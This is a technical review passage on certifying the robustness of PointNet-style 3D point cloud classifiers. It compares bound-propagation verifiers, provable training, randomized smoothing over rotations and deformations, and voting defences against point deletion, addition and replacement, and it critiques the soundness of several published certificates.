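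MaxLin's 2024 tests included another such bound, Ti-Lin, for comparison. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. Ti-Lin uses up to two of the inputs and minimises the average gap between the bound and the true maximum. In the example, it gives the hull's other face, 0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂. Both faces have an average height of 0.625 over the box, compared with 1 for DeepPoly's constant.

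On PointNet the gain from Ti-Lin is tiny. Xiao and colleagues compared the three bounds under point shifts.

| Network | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | Ti-Lin | Time, 3DCertify | Time, Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points, ordinary training | 74.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% | 13.0 s | 7.7 s |
| 32 points, ordinary training | 56.5% | 56.5% | 58.1% | 25.4 s | 14.0 s |
| 64 points, ordinary training | 28.1% | 28.1% | 29.7% | 81.2 s | 30.8 s |
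| 64 points, adversarial training | 12.1% | 12.1% | 13.6% | 177.0 s | 42.3 s |
| 64 points, provable training | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 174.9 s | 32.8 s |

Each of Ti-Lin's gains amounts to one extra object out of about 60. 3DCertify's hulls add nothing over DeepPoly's constant here, although they helped considerably with rotation of larger clouds. The rows probably use different shift sizes, since the ordinary network would otherwise look more robust than the adversarially trained one. In the last row, all three methods certify the same share. How the network was trained seems to matter more than the pooling bound.

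### Training a network that is easier to certify

Lorenz and colleagues tested this directly for independent shifts of up to 0.01 in every coordinate. They compared ordinary training with two alternatives. One was adversarial training, which replaces training clouds with altered versions that raise the network's error. Their variant uses a gradient to estimate the most harmful direction for each coordinate, then shifts the coordinate one step in that direction.

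At each step, provable training uses interval arithmetic instead of attacks to bound every class score over the whole perturbation set. It then adjusts the weights so that the true class scores highest even when its score is at its lower bound and the other scores are at their upper bounds. Interval arithmetic is crude, but the network can learn weights that keep the intervals narrow.

| Pooling | Training | Accuracy, 64 points | Certified, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified, 256 points |
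|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Ordinary | 85.7% | 0.0% | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Max | Adversarial | 84.4% | 22.2% | 85.6% | 3.2% |
| Max | Provable | 77.6% | 91.4% | 79.1% | 84.7% |
| Average | Ordinary | 81.9% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | Adversarial | 80.1% | 47.7% | 80.7% | 43.7% |
| Average | Provable | 72.7% | 85.3% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

With max pooling and 64 points, the certified share rises from zero after ordinary training to 22.2% after adversarial training and 91.4% after provable training. Accuracy falls from 85.7% to 77.6%. The certified shares are again percentages of correctly classified objects, so the certified accuracy of the provably trained network is about 71%.

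The average-pooling rows isolate the effect of the pooling layer. Averaging is linear, so DeepPoly passes bounds through it exactly for any number of points. After adversarial training, the certified share with average pooling barely changes between 64 and 256 points, while with max pooling it drops from 22.2% to 3.2%. Provable training reverses the order, giving max pooling higher accuracy and a higher certified share than average pooling. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the intervals used in training, which are less precise for average pooling.

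They also used provable training on a max-pooling network with clouds of 2,048 points. It reached 77.4% accuracy and 94.9% certification, or a certified accuracy of about 73%, so a large pool does not by itself prevent certification. If training has already made every feature's range narrow, a constant upper limit on the maximum is only slightly too high. This would also explain why the three pooling bounds tied on Xiao and colleagues' provably trained network. Provable training lowers accuracy by roughly eight percentage points, and the network has to be trained this way from the start. These results don't show whether a PointNet already trained in the ordinary way can be certified.

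### What a shift of 0.01 means on a car

A car 4.5 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high fits in a sphere of radius 2.54 metres, which the usual scaling shrinks to a radius of 1. A shift of 0.01 is therefore about 2.5 centimetres in each coordinate, or up to 4.4 centimetres diagonally.

That is close to the measurement noise of a lidar. Geiger and colleagues give the distance accuracy of the KITTI scanner as 2 centimetres. If this is the standard deviation of normally distributed errors, about one point in five has an error of more than 2.5 centimetres. The certificate requires every point to stay within its limit, but if the beam runs along one of the axes, about 200 points on a car with 1,000 points would fall outside the perturbation set. A limit of 8 centimetres would contain all 1,000 points in about 94% of scans. On the scaled car, that is a shift of 0.03, three times the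 shift in the table.

The comparison gets worse if the scanner is directly behind the car and records only its back. A panel 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high fits in a sphere of radius 1.17 metres, so 0.01 after scaling corresponds to only 1.2 centimetres, while the scanner's noise stays the same. A fixed limit after scaling therefore allows less physical movement when the scanner records less of the object.

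### The T-Net problem

The networks in these tests leave out PointNet's T-Nets, which help to bring objects into a common pose. For coordinates p₁, p₂, p₃ and one column m₁, m₂, m₃ of the matrix that a T-Net predicts, the new coordinate is

p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃.

In an ordinary layer the weights are fixed numbers. Here the matrix entries change with the cloud, so each term is a product of two uncertain quantities. A product is not linear, and the relaxations for ReLUs and max pooling do not apply to it. (Some camera-lidar fusion layers contain products of the same kind.)

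3DVerifier, the system of Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), encloses each product between two linear functions. Let p lie between l and u, and let m lie between L and U. Both p − l and m − L are then at least zero, and so is their product:

(p − l)(m − L) ≥ 0.

Multiplying out and rearranging gives the lower bound

pm ≥ Lp + lm − lL.

For the upper bound, p − l and U − m are both at least zero, so (p − l)(U − m) ≥ 0 and

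pm ≤ Up + lm − lU.

Both bounds are sound whether the numbers are positive or negative. Mu and colleagues use a longer derivation, adapted from a verifier for transformers by Shi and colleagues. They look for the linear functions that are closest to the product on average without crossing it. Each bound has two equally good solutions, and they choose one.

The lower bound is too low by (p − l)(m − L), which is at most the width of p's range times the width of m's range. Suppose p lies in [0.49, 0.51] and m in [0.9, 1.1]. The product can be anywhere from 0.441 to 0.561, but the two linear functions are never more than 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 apart. The bounds are therefore tight when both ranges are narrow. They loosen quickly as the matrix entries become uncertain, and those entries are the output of a T-Net that has its own global pool.

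To save time, 3DVerifier expresses each product as a linear function of the original coordinates when it reaches the multiplication. For later layers, it substitutes backwards to the multiplication and then uses these functions to reach the input, without going back through the T-Net each time.

Mu and colleagues argue that T-Nets are worth this effort. In their comparison, a 13-layer PointNet reached 81.3% training accuracy with a T-Net and 74.1% without one, even though the version without it had more parameters. But Lorenz and colleagues' PointNet, which had no T-Net, classified 85.7% of test objects correctly from 64 points. Only one of the T-Net networks in Mu and colleagues' certification tests did better, at 86.8%. Mu and colleagues list only one T-Net among their network's layers, while the original PointNet has two.

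### 3DVerifier's radii and run times

For each object, 3DVerifier searches for the largest shift it can certify, called the certified radius. It starts with a shift of 0.05 and adjusts it up to ten times, raising it when the proof succeeds and lowering it when the proof fails. The table shows results for max pooling and shifts limited in each coordinate, averaged over 100 ModelNet40 objects. The last column gives the average shift at which the Carlini-Wagner attack changed the label.

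| Points | Layers | T-Net | Accuracy | Certified radius | Time | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 | No | 73.6% | 0.0137 | 0.4 s | 0.034 |
| 64 | 9 | No | 81.2% | 0.0051 | 8.3 s | 0.020 |
| 512 | 9 | No | 82.1% | 0.0048 | 60 s | 0.030 |
| 1,024 | 5 | No | 77.8% | 0.0135 | 14 s | 0.064 |
| 64 | 9 | Yes | 81.9% | 0.541 | 4.3 s | 0.846 |
| 64 | 13 | Yes | 86.8% | 0.122 | 24 s | 0.218 |
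| 512 | 9 | Yes | 84.6% | 0.109 | 56 s | 0.693 |
| 1,024 | 9 | Yes | 80.2% | 0.374 | 128 s | 0.758 |

For the networks without T-Nets, the times cover one step of the search. If the same holds for those with T-Nets, a full search on 1,024 points takes about 20 minutes per object.

3DCertify certified smaller radii than 3DVerifier on the same networks and took longer. With 64 points and nine layers, its average radius was 0.0036, and each step took 51 seconds. On the nine-layer network with 512 points, it stopped after a few objects, so Mu and colleagues compared the two systems on ten objects instead. 3DVerifier averaged 0.0052 in 58 seconds, and 3DCertify averaged 0.0030 in 487 seconds.

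Without a T-Net, the nine-layer radius of 0.0051 is about 1.3 centimetres on the car. The attack needed four times that shift on average, so the true limit for a typical object lies between the two values. Ordinary networks often keep their label when attacked with shifts of 0.01, but the bounds are too loose to prove it, which helps explain the 0% in Lorenz and colleagues' training comparison.

3DVerifier can also limit the Euclidean length of the shift, which gives the nine-layer, 64-point network an average radius of 0.0209. This radius makes more sense as a limit on the combined movement of all the points, although the preprint's definition applies it to each point separately. A sphere of that radius around each point would contain a box reaching 0.012 in each coordinate, more than twice the radius of 0.0051 computed for boxes directly.

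The radii with T-Nets are harder to believe. On a car scaled to the unit sphere, a radius of 0.541 would let every point move 1.4 metres in each coordinate. Two objects with different labels cannot both have certified radii of more than half the distance between them, because the cloud halfway between them would have to have both labels. If both radii are 0.541, the objects must therefore be at least 1.08 apart in a sphere only 2 across, and a table and a desk are surely closer than that once their points are matched.

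A difference in the scale of the data could explain this. The attack distances are also far larger with T-Nets than without, which fits that explanation but could also mean that the attack was weak. Mu and colleagues left a second attack out of these tests because it succeeded on fewer than 10% of objects. Until the scale is known, the T-Net radii cannot be reliably converted into centimetres, and they do not show that T-Nets make PointNet a hundred times more robust.

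Like attacks, PCV provides only an upper limit on robustness, because it only searches for errors. Sarker and colleagues define PCV in terms of the set of outputs that each layer can reach, but their published algorithm never computes such a set. It moves each coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the network's error, adds random noise, and records whether the label changes. They ran it on 908 objects from ten classes with seven values of ε.

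### Is 3DVerifier sound?

The bounds for products are correct, as the derivation shows, but the printed bound for max pooling is wrong. When no point is certain to supply the maximum, the preprint gives the upper bound as y ≤ xₖ, where xₖ is the value with the largest upper limit. In the two-input example, xₖ is x₂, whose upper limit is 1. At x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0, the maximum is 0.25, but the printed bound would limit it to 0. A verifier that used this rule could certify a network that gives the wrong answer.

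The constant uₖ, the upper limit of that value, would be sound. DeepPoly uses this rule, and Mu and colleagues write that they based their relaxation on DeepPoly, so the formula may be a misprint. The preprint has other slips. Its worked example gives lower limits of −2 and −1 for two quantities that are equal by definition.

The published radii do not settle the matter. With max pooling, 3DVerifier's radii are 42% to 73% larger than 3DCertify's, which is surprising if it uses a constant where 3DCertify uses a tighter hull. An upper bound that is too low could explain this. But 3DVerifier's radii are also 29% and 52% larger in the two 64-point tests with average pooling, which neither system needs to relax, so something other than the pooling rule must account for at least part of the difference.

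One row of the T-Net results raises a separate doubt. For 64 points, average pooling, five layers and shifts limited in each coordinate, the smallest certified radius over the test objects is 0.021, but the smallest shift with which the attack succeeded is 0.01. If both numbers cover the same objects, they contradict each other, because every object would be certified against a shift of 0.01. Truncated decimals can't explain the gap, since even 0.019 is below 0.021. A misprint, different sets of objects or different ways of measuring the shift could explain it without any fault in the proofs. An unsound bound could also explain it, and the max-pooling formula isn't ruled out as the source. Although this row uses average pooling at the main pool, the T-Net that Mu and colleagues describe for their 13-layer network contains a max pool.

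Mu and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in the journal *Machine Learning* in November 2022 and released their code. If the code uses the constant, the pooling step is sound and the printed formula only has a typing error. If it uses the variable, the max-pooling radii are not certificates. Anyone who wants to rely on those radii should check that line of the code first.

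## Randomized smoothing against rotation, deformation and small shifts

Smoothing avoids the pooling and T-Net problems because it only requires running the network and counting the predicted labels. But Cohen and colleagues add noise to every coordinate separately, which suits rotation poorly. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) reports that ModelNet40 test clouds have an average Euclidean length of 19.17, measured over all coordinates together. Rotating such a cloud by 2 degrees moves it by about 0.55 in the same measure if its points are spread evenly around the centre. With noise of σ = 0.1 and 10,000 noisy copies, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.32, even if the network labels every copy correctly.

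### Smoothing over the angle

*3DeformRS* (Pérez et al., 2022) adds noise to the rotation angle. Its smoothed network classifies many copies of the point cloud, each rotated by a random angle drawn uniformly between −λ and λ, and returns the most frequent label.

The certificate follows from comparing two ranges of angles. Suppose the network receives a cloud that someone has already turned by δ. Turning it by a further random angle ε is the same as turning the original by δ + ε, so the smoothed network now samples angles between δ − λ and δ + λ. Both ranges are 2λ wide, and they differ only by a strip of width |δ| at each end. In the worst case, the base network gives the top label everywhere in the strip that drops out and the runner-up everywhere in the strip that comes in. The top label's share pA then falls by |δ|/(2λ), and the runner-up's share pB rises by the same amount. The top label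 stays ahead as long as

|δ| < λ(pA − pB).

Suppose λ is 30 degrees and the network labels 950 of 1,000 randomly turned copies "chair". With 99.9% confidence, the true share of "chair" labels is at least about 92.5%, which leaves at most 7.5% for any other label. The certified radius is then 30 × (0.925 − 0.075) = 25.5 degrees. If all 1,000 copies were labeled "chair", it would be 29.6 degrees.

The formula never gives a radius above λ, so certifying large angles requires a wide range, and the base network has to recognise the object across most of it. At λ = 180 degrees the range covers the full circle, so the smoothed network averages over the same set of angles however the cloud is turned. Its output is therefore exactly invariant to rotation for any base network, but the prediction may still be wrong.

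For parameters without a natural limit, such as the amount of shear, Pérez and colleagues use Gaussian noise and calculate the radius with Cohen and colleagues' formula, which gives it in units of the parameter. The method draws only one or two random numbers, rather than one for each of the 3,072 coordinates of a 1,024-point cloud.

Pérez and colleagues tested four networks on 1,024-point clouds, with 1,000 copies per certificate and a failure probability of 0.1%. The table gives the networks' average certified radii for rotation about the vertical axis, converted to degrees.

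| Network | Accuracy, ModelNet40 | Radius, ModelNet40 | Accuracy, ScanObjectNN | Radius, ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 85.9% | 151° | 71.4% | 17° |
| PointNet++ | 90.0% | 83° | 83.5% | 22° |
| DGCNN | 90.0% | 74° | 78.0% | 18° |
| CurveNet | 93.8% | 44° | 81.5% | 29° |

PointNet is the least accurate of the four networks on ModelNet40 but has by far the largest radius there. Pérez and colleagues attribute this to its training, which included random rotations about the vertical axis. If misclassified objects count as zero, its average radius could not exceed 155 degrees, so its predictions stayed the same through almost every rotation. For ScanObjectNN, they trained it without rotations, and its radius there is the smallest of the four.

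These averages somewhat overstate robustness because Pérez and colleagues tried several values of λ for each object and kept the largest radius. Each λ defines a different smoothed network, and a car would have to use one chosen before it saw the object. Each additional attempt also adds to the possible error. In their comparison with 3DCertify, they tried up to 18 values, which could raise the failure rate per object from 0.1% to as much as 1.8%.

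### Deformations whose parameters do not add

The derivation relied on the fact that two successive rotations around a fixed axis equal one rotation by the sum of their angles. *TPC*, by Chu, Li and Li, sorts deformations by whether they have a similar property.

Vertical-axis rotation, shear and twist are all additive in this sense, so smoothing over their parameters works directly. Rotation about arbitrary axes is not. Two rotations always combine into a single rotation, but 10 degrees about x followed by 10 degrees about y is not 20 degrees about an axis in between. General linear maps have a similar problem, which Chu, Li and Li handle with a formula of their own. Tapering is worse, because two tapers do not even make a taper. They scale x and y by

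(1 + αz)(1 + βz) = 1 + (α + β)z + αβz²,

and no single taper produces the z² term.

For tapering and general rotation, Chu, Li and Li return to adding noise to the coordinates and certify a grid of deformed clouds, each with its own radius. If every deformed cloud in between lies within the radius of the nearest certified one, the whole range of deformations is certified.

In a unit sphere, changing the taper by Δθ moves each point by at most Δθ/2, and so moves a cloud of N points by at most √N·Δθ/2. With M equal steps from −R to R, no taper is further than R/M from the grid, so the condition is

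R√N/(2M) ≤ certified radius.

With tapers of up to ±0.5 and a radius of 0.128 at every grid point, M must be at least 16 for a 64-point cloud and at least 63 for a 1,024-point cloud. Chu, Li and Li use 10,000 noisy copies at each grid point and divide the 0.1% failure probability among the grid points, so the guarantee for the whole range holds with 99.9% confidence.

General rotation needs a three-dimensional grid, with two dimensions for the axis and one for the angle. By the paper's formula, covering every rotation of up to 15 degrees for a 64-point cloud, again with a radius of 0.128, takes more than 10,000 rotations and so over 100 million network runs. The reported inference times of 3 to 11 milliseconds per cloud presumably cover a single prediction, not a certificate.

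The need for deformation parameters to add also limits 3DeformRS. Pérez and colleagues apply the random deformation to the original cloud and prove that the prediction stays the same when the centre of the parameter range shifts within a certified radius. A deployed network instead receives an already deformed cloud and applies a random deformation to that. The two procedures are equivalent only if the parameters add, so the published radii for tapering, rotation about two or three axes and general affine maps do not carry over to such a network.

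The next table gives certified accuracy from *TPC* on a random subset of ModelNet40 test objects, with 99.9% confidence. PointNet used 64 points. Smoothing works on CurveNet without changes, while bound propagation would need new relaxations because CurveNet links points into curves.

| Deformation | Range | PointNet | CurveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, vertical axis | ±180° | 81.3% | 85.4% |
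| Twist | ±180° | 64.3% | 86.2% |
| Shear | 0.2 | 77.7% | 87.8% |
| Taper | ±0.2 | 76.5% | 88.6% |
| Any linear map | 0.2 | 59.9% | 77.7% |

For rotation about any axis, PointNet reached 78.5% at 5 degrees, 69.2% at 10 degrees and 55.5% at 15 degrees.

### Comparison with 3DCertify

The closest comparison between 3DeformRS and 3DCertify is a test in which Pérez and colleagues used 3DCertify's network weights and rotations of ±3 degrees about the vertical axis. With 64 points per object, 3DeformRS certified 97.8% of the correctly classified objects and 3DCertify certified 93.5%. With 1,024 points, 3DeformRS certified 100% and 3DCertify certified 37.1%.

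The gap suggests, but doesn't prove, that most of 3DCertify's failures on large clouds come from loose bounds rather than errors by PointNet. Even when the base network gives all 1,000 copies the same label, it could still be wrong at up to 0.7% of the angles they are drawn from, whereas 3DCertify's certificates rule out even these errors.

*TPC* also reports higher certified accuracy than 3DCertify, but Chu, Li and Li trained their own PointNet, and their conversion of 3DCertify's results is doubtful. For rotations of ±60 degrees about the vertical axis, they report 83.8% for their method and 81.0% for 3DCertify. The 81.0% is 3DCertify's 95.7% multiplied by an accuracy of about 84.6%. Using the 92% accuracy on 3DCertify's own test objects would instead give 88%, above *TPC*'s 83.8%. For ±5 degrees about all three axes, *TPC* still leads after the same correction, by 69.2% to 54%. *TPC*'s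 most striking comparison, 83.8% against 20.3% for a twist of ±20 degrees, uses 3DCertify runs that apparently did not split the range.

Smoothing gives lower certified accuracy than provable training when each coordinate can shift independently by up to 0.01. *TPC* reaches 64.4% certified accuracy at 64 points and 47.0% at 256, while Lorenz and colleagues' provably trained PointNet reaches 70.9% and 67.0%. The Euclidean ball that smoothing certifies has to contain the whole box of possible shifts, so its radius must grow with the square root of the number of points, from 0.14 at 64 points to 0.28 at 256. Chu, Li and Li cite a proof that no smoothing method can avoid this growth.

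### Networks with built-in rotation invariance

Schuchardt and Günnemann proved that if a network's answer does not depend on how an object is rotated, a certificate for small shifts holds in every pose. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so smoothing a rotation-invariant network gives another rotation-invariant network. If the smoothed network is certified within a radius r of a cloud X, it must give the same label to any cloud X′ that can be rotated to within r of X. A standard matrix calculation finds the rotation that brings X′ closest to X.

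They tested this on ModelNet40 with versions of PointNet and DGCNN that first align each cloud with its principal axes. They displaced each cloud at random by a length of 0.1, rotated it by up to 10 degrees about a random axis and smoothed with σ = 0.1. The ordinary certificate covered almost no objects at 2 degrees, as expected from the lengths at the start of this section. The invariance-aware certificate covered nearly the same share of objects at every angle.

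Schuchardt and Günnemann also derived the best certificate possible from the vote shares and the invariance alone. In theory it is strictly stronger than the simpler method, but in the rotation test it certified no additional objects. The difference matters only when the noise is large relative to the cloud.

Invariance extends a shift certificate to every pose but does not enlarge the shifts it covers. It may even shrink them, because smoothing depends on networks tolerating Gaussian noise. Chowdhury and colleagues found in 2026 that three networks with built-in rotation invariance were among the most sensitive to such noise on four of five datasets. Alignment by principal axes, the method Schuchardt and Günnemann used, had the same weakness. Training can restore some robustness. After Chowdhury and colleagues retrained the invariant network RIConv++ on rotated, noisy and partly hidden copies,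 it tied for the best average accuracy on a separate set of 15 kinds of corruption.

### FreqCert and the moving graph

FreqCert, from Zhou, Wang and Chen's *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, uses votes without adding noise. It links each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph, gives closer pairs a higher weight, and forms the graph's Laplacian matrix. The matrix's eigenvectors serve as waves on the cloud, varying slowly from point to point when their eigenvalues are small and quickly when they are large.

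FreqCert keeps the 128 lowest-frequency waves and assigns each point to the wave that is strongest there. It divides the frequencies into 32 overlapping bands and draws 128 points for each band, favouring points whose dominant wave lies near the band's centre. It classifies each of these slices separately and outputs the majority label. The certificate is meant to give a combined movement of all the points that is too small to change more than 15 of the 32 slices.

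On ModelNet40, Zhou and colleagues report that FreqCert certifies some objects up to a combined movement of 0.12, compared with 0.02 for randomized smoothing. For ScanObjectNN, they plot curves without stating values. FreqCert still has higher certified accuracy than randomized smoothing there, but its accuracy falls faster than on ModelNet40.

The proof does not support these radii. When points move, the distances between them change, and so do the graph, its Laplacian and the eigenvectors. Zhou and colleagues use the same eigenvectors before and after the movement and never bound how far they can rotate. The change can also be abrupt. If two points are equally far from a third and tie for the last place among its neighbours, the slightest shift breaks the tie, and a link with a weight close to 1 switches from one to the other. In the published algorithm, a point's dominant wave depends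 only on the eigenvectors, so only a change in the eigenvectors, which the proof leaves out, could change the assignment.

The argument would fail even with a fixed graph. Zhou and colleagues infer that a slice keeps its label if it keeps the same points, but the base classifier may label the slice differently once those points have moved. Voting proofs work when an attacker leaves most slices unchanged, but a small shift of every point changes all 32.

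The algebra also contains errors. One step requires 2x + x² to be less than x/2, which is false for every positive x. Another moves a factor of √128 from the denominator to the numerator, which makes the main radius 64 times larger than the proof's thresholds allow. Correcting that error alone would reduce a radius of 0.12 to 0.002.

The smoothing baseline was also unusually weak. Zhou and colleagues set σ = 0.5, which moves each point by 0.8 on average in a sphere of radius 1. *TPC* had already certified 77.3% of objects at a radius of 0.1 in 2022, using less noise and a 256-point PointNet. FreqCert was therefore not the first certificate for such movements, although Zhou and colleagues believed it was. It may still be a useful practical defence. Its accuracy stayed above 70% under a gradient attack with a total movement of 1.0, though its random choice of points may have hindered the attack.

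### The price of a smoothed guarantee

Certification itself is fast for small deformations. On one processor, Pérez and colleagues' method took about 40 seconds for each λ, apparently for all 100 test objects, while 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds for 1 degree and 89,000 for 10 degrees. The network can process the copies in parallel, and a graphics card cut the 40 seconds to under 8.

The larger computational load comes during use, because the guarantee applies only to the smoothed network. If a scanner turns ten times a second, certifying one object in every sweep with 1,000 copies would require 10,000 network runs a second.

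Smoothed classifiers tend to lose accuracy under coordinate noise (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025), but smoothing over a deformation can reduce accuracy much less. When Pérez and colleagues trained PointNet++ and DGCNN on randomly deformed objects, certified accuracy generally rose and ordinary accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

A failure probability of 0.1% per object allows for two or three invalid certificates among ModelNet40's 2,468 test objects. At ten certificates a second, it allows for 36 an hour. An invalid certificate rests on an overestimate of the top label's share, but the label may still be correct. Pérez and colleagues varied the failure probability from 1% to 0.001% and saw almost no change in certified accuracy, so the risk can be reduced with little loss.

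### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argued in 2025 that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. An input that has already been altered can be certified, and they warn that a published radius can help attackers by showing them where not to search. A certificate for one measure of change also leaves gaps under another, as the 2-degree rotation shows. Cullen and colleagues fear "security theater", in which users trust the word "guarantee" and neglect other protections.

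The best reply came two years earlier, in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which argues that certification offers a way out of the contest between attackers and defenders (ℓp is a family of measures of the size of a change). This is an advantage when something physically limits the attacker. If the smoothed network labels an untouched object correctly and the certificate covers ±60 degrees, no attack that only rotates the cloud within that range can succeed, whether or not anyone notices the tampering. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant in this case. Their objection applies when nobody knows the attacker's limits or the true label, which is the normal situation on a road.

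Software flaws can also make a certificate wrong, whichever of the two arguments it rests on. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable flaws in a certifier that relies on Lipschitz constants, two caused by programming errors and one by rounding in computer arithmetic. One of the flaws let anyone who chose a network's initial weights obtain certificates for inputs that were not robust. Smoothing uses different code, but its certificates also depend on a correct implementation of its theorem.

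Nor does a certificate for turning or shifting points restrict an attacker who can add false lidar returns or make real ones disappear.

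## Guarantees when points are deleted, added or replaced

A cloud of 1,024 points is a list of 3,072 coordinates. Deleting one point leaves 3,069, so the two lists cannot be subtracted to measure how far the input has moved. Shift certificates depend on that measurement because they cover a box or ball of radius ε around the original list. They cannot cover a shorter or longer list, however large ε is.

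PointNet partly avoids this problem because it takes the maximum of each feature over all points, and duplicates don't change a maximum. Deleting a point therefore has the same effect as moving it exactly onto a surviving neighbour, so a shift certificate also covers deletions in which every lost point has a survivor within ε. In practice ε is too small. If 1,024 random points cover a sphere of radius 1, the nearest neighbour is about 0.055 away on average, while a shift of 0.01 in each coordinate moves a point at most 0.017. When an obstacle hides one side of an object, the lost points have no survivors nearby.

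### Critical points

A small example shows what PointNet tolerates without any further proof. Suppose five points have these values for two features just before the pool:

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The pooled values are 0.9, from A, and 0.7, from D, which makes A and D the critical points. Deleting any or all of B, C and E leaves both maxima unchanged, so the network's output stays exactly the same.

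The theorem by Qi and colleagues also covers added points. A new point does not change the output if its features do not exceed the pooled values, here 0.9 and 0.7. Qi and colleagues mapped the harmless positions for a given object by running points from all over a cube through the network and keeping those that met this condition. Any cloud that contains the critical points and stays inside the mapped region gives the same output.

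This guarantee is exact, but it depends on which points the attacker chooses. PointNet pools 1,024 features, so in principle every point of a 1,024-point cloud could be critical, and the theorem would then not protect against any deletion. In a PointNet with T-Nets, the critical points of each T-Net's pool must also be kept, because losing one can change the predicted matrix and therefore every feature.

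PointNet handles random losses well, unlike VoxNet, which reads the points as a grid of 32 × 32 × 32 cells and fell from 86.3% to 46.0% accuracy when half the points were missing. PointNet handles random additions poorly, because a stray point far from the object can supply many maxima at once. Li, Ma and Yin (2026), in *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification*, list scores from ModelNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted clouds that divides each network's errors by those of a reference network. PointNet scores 0.500 when points are removed from all over the cloud and 2.980 when stray points are added all over it. Li, Ma and Yin's defence counts how many maxima each point supplies and discards the points that supply the most. It lowers the error on most of their tests but provides no guarantee.

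### A bound for any k deletions

To cover an attacker who picks the critical points, sort the values of one feature from largest to smallest. Deleting points cannot raise the maximum. It also cannot push the maximum below the (k+1)-th largest value, because that would take at least k + 1 deletions. After at most k deletions, then,

(k+1)-th largest value ≤ pooled feature ≤ largest value.

An attacker can reach the upper end of the interval by deleting nothing and the lower end by deleting the k points with the largest values, so no tighter interval exists for a single feature.

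For the five points and k = 1, feature 1 lies in [0.8, 0.9] and feature 2 in [0.6, 0.7]. Suppose the network keeps its label as long as

feature 1 + feature 2 − 1.3

is positive. The lower limits give 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.3 = 0.1, so no single deletion changes the label. For k = 2 the lower limits fall to 0.3 and 0.5, and the proof fails. It fails for good reason, since deleting A and B leaves 0.3 + 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.3.

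In a real PointNet, ordinary bound propagation would then carry the intervals through the final classifier. This is much less work than certifying shifts, because the surviving points do not move. Every value before the pool is therefore known exactly, and only the 768 ReLUs in the final classifier might need a relaxation.

The bound becomes loose when it combines features, because the intervals are computed as if an attacker could delete a different point for each feature. With 1.45 in place of 1.3 in the example, the lower limits give −0.05 for k = 1, and the proof fails. But a single deletion can remove only A or D, not both, and either one leaves a sum of 1.5 and a positive result of 0.05. With 1,024 features and k = 10, the intervals allow for 1,024 different sets of ten deletions at once.

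For k = 1 the intervals are unnecessary. Only removing a critical point can change the output, so running the final classifier once per critical point gives the exact answer. The bound is useful for larger k, where there are too many combinations to try. It should work best on dense clouds, because neighbouring points have similar features and the eleventh-largest value is probably close to the largest. But on a car with 50 returns, the eleventh-largest value may come from a different part of the car.

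No published PointNet verifier appears to use this bound, but Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) derive it for graph neural networks in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*. In these networks, each node of a graph collects features from its neighbours, sometimes by taking the maximum. An attacker may delete or insert up to a fixed number of links. When every link can be deleted and none can be inserted, their lower bound on the maximum is the one above, and they prove that it is tight. PointNet's pool is the special case of a single node linked to every point. In their worked example, which allows one change, accounting for that limit raises the lower bound from −3 to 2.

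Their verifier, GNNev, uses such limits to speed up an exact search. The search removes the looseness because it requires the same links to be missing for every feature, but it takes a lot of computation. In their tests on three-layer networks, GNNev's performance with max aggregation dropped once the attacker could delete five or more links. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, replace the general-purpose solver with quick checks. When a check is inconclusive, their tool fixes one uncertain link as present or absent and tries again. The same branching would suit PointNet, though in the worst case the number of branches doubles with each uncertain point.

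The bound fails when points are added. In the graph problem, the attacker chooses from a list of possible links to nodes with known features, but a false lidar point can lie anywhere. Each pooled feature could therefore rise to the highest value the network gives at any position in space, and a single point may be enough to raise many features.

### PointGuard's random subsets

Voting limits the influence of each point without requiring access to the network's internals. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) draws 10,000 random subsets of 16 points from a cloud of 2,048, labels each subset with an ordinary classifier and returns the most frequent label. If only a few points are altered, most subsets contain none of them.

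The certificate compares the possible subsets of the original cloud with those of the altered one. Subsets that contain only untouched points belong to both, and the classifier labels them the same way each time. Let n be the number of points, s the subset size and k the number of altered points, and write C(n, s) for the number of ways to choose s points from n. The share of original subsets that contain at least one altered point is

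h = 1 − C(n − k, s)/C(n, s).

If the attacker replaces k points, a share h of the old subsets disappears and an equal share of new ones takes their place. In the worst case, every lost subset voted for the winner and every new one votes for the runner-up. With original vote shares pA and pB, the winner stays ahead if

pA − pB > 2h.

Deletion only removes subsets, so the condition relaxes to pA − pB > h. Addition removes none but creates new ones, and the condition becomes

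pA − pB > C(n + k, s)/C(n, s) − 1.

For 30 replaced points, h is about 0.21, so the winning class needs a lead of 42 percentage points. If the vote is 75% to 25%, the three conditions certify 36 replaced points, 52 added points or 86 deleted points. Liu, Jia and Gong proved that nobody can certify more from the vote shares without making assumptions about the classifier.

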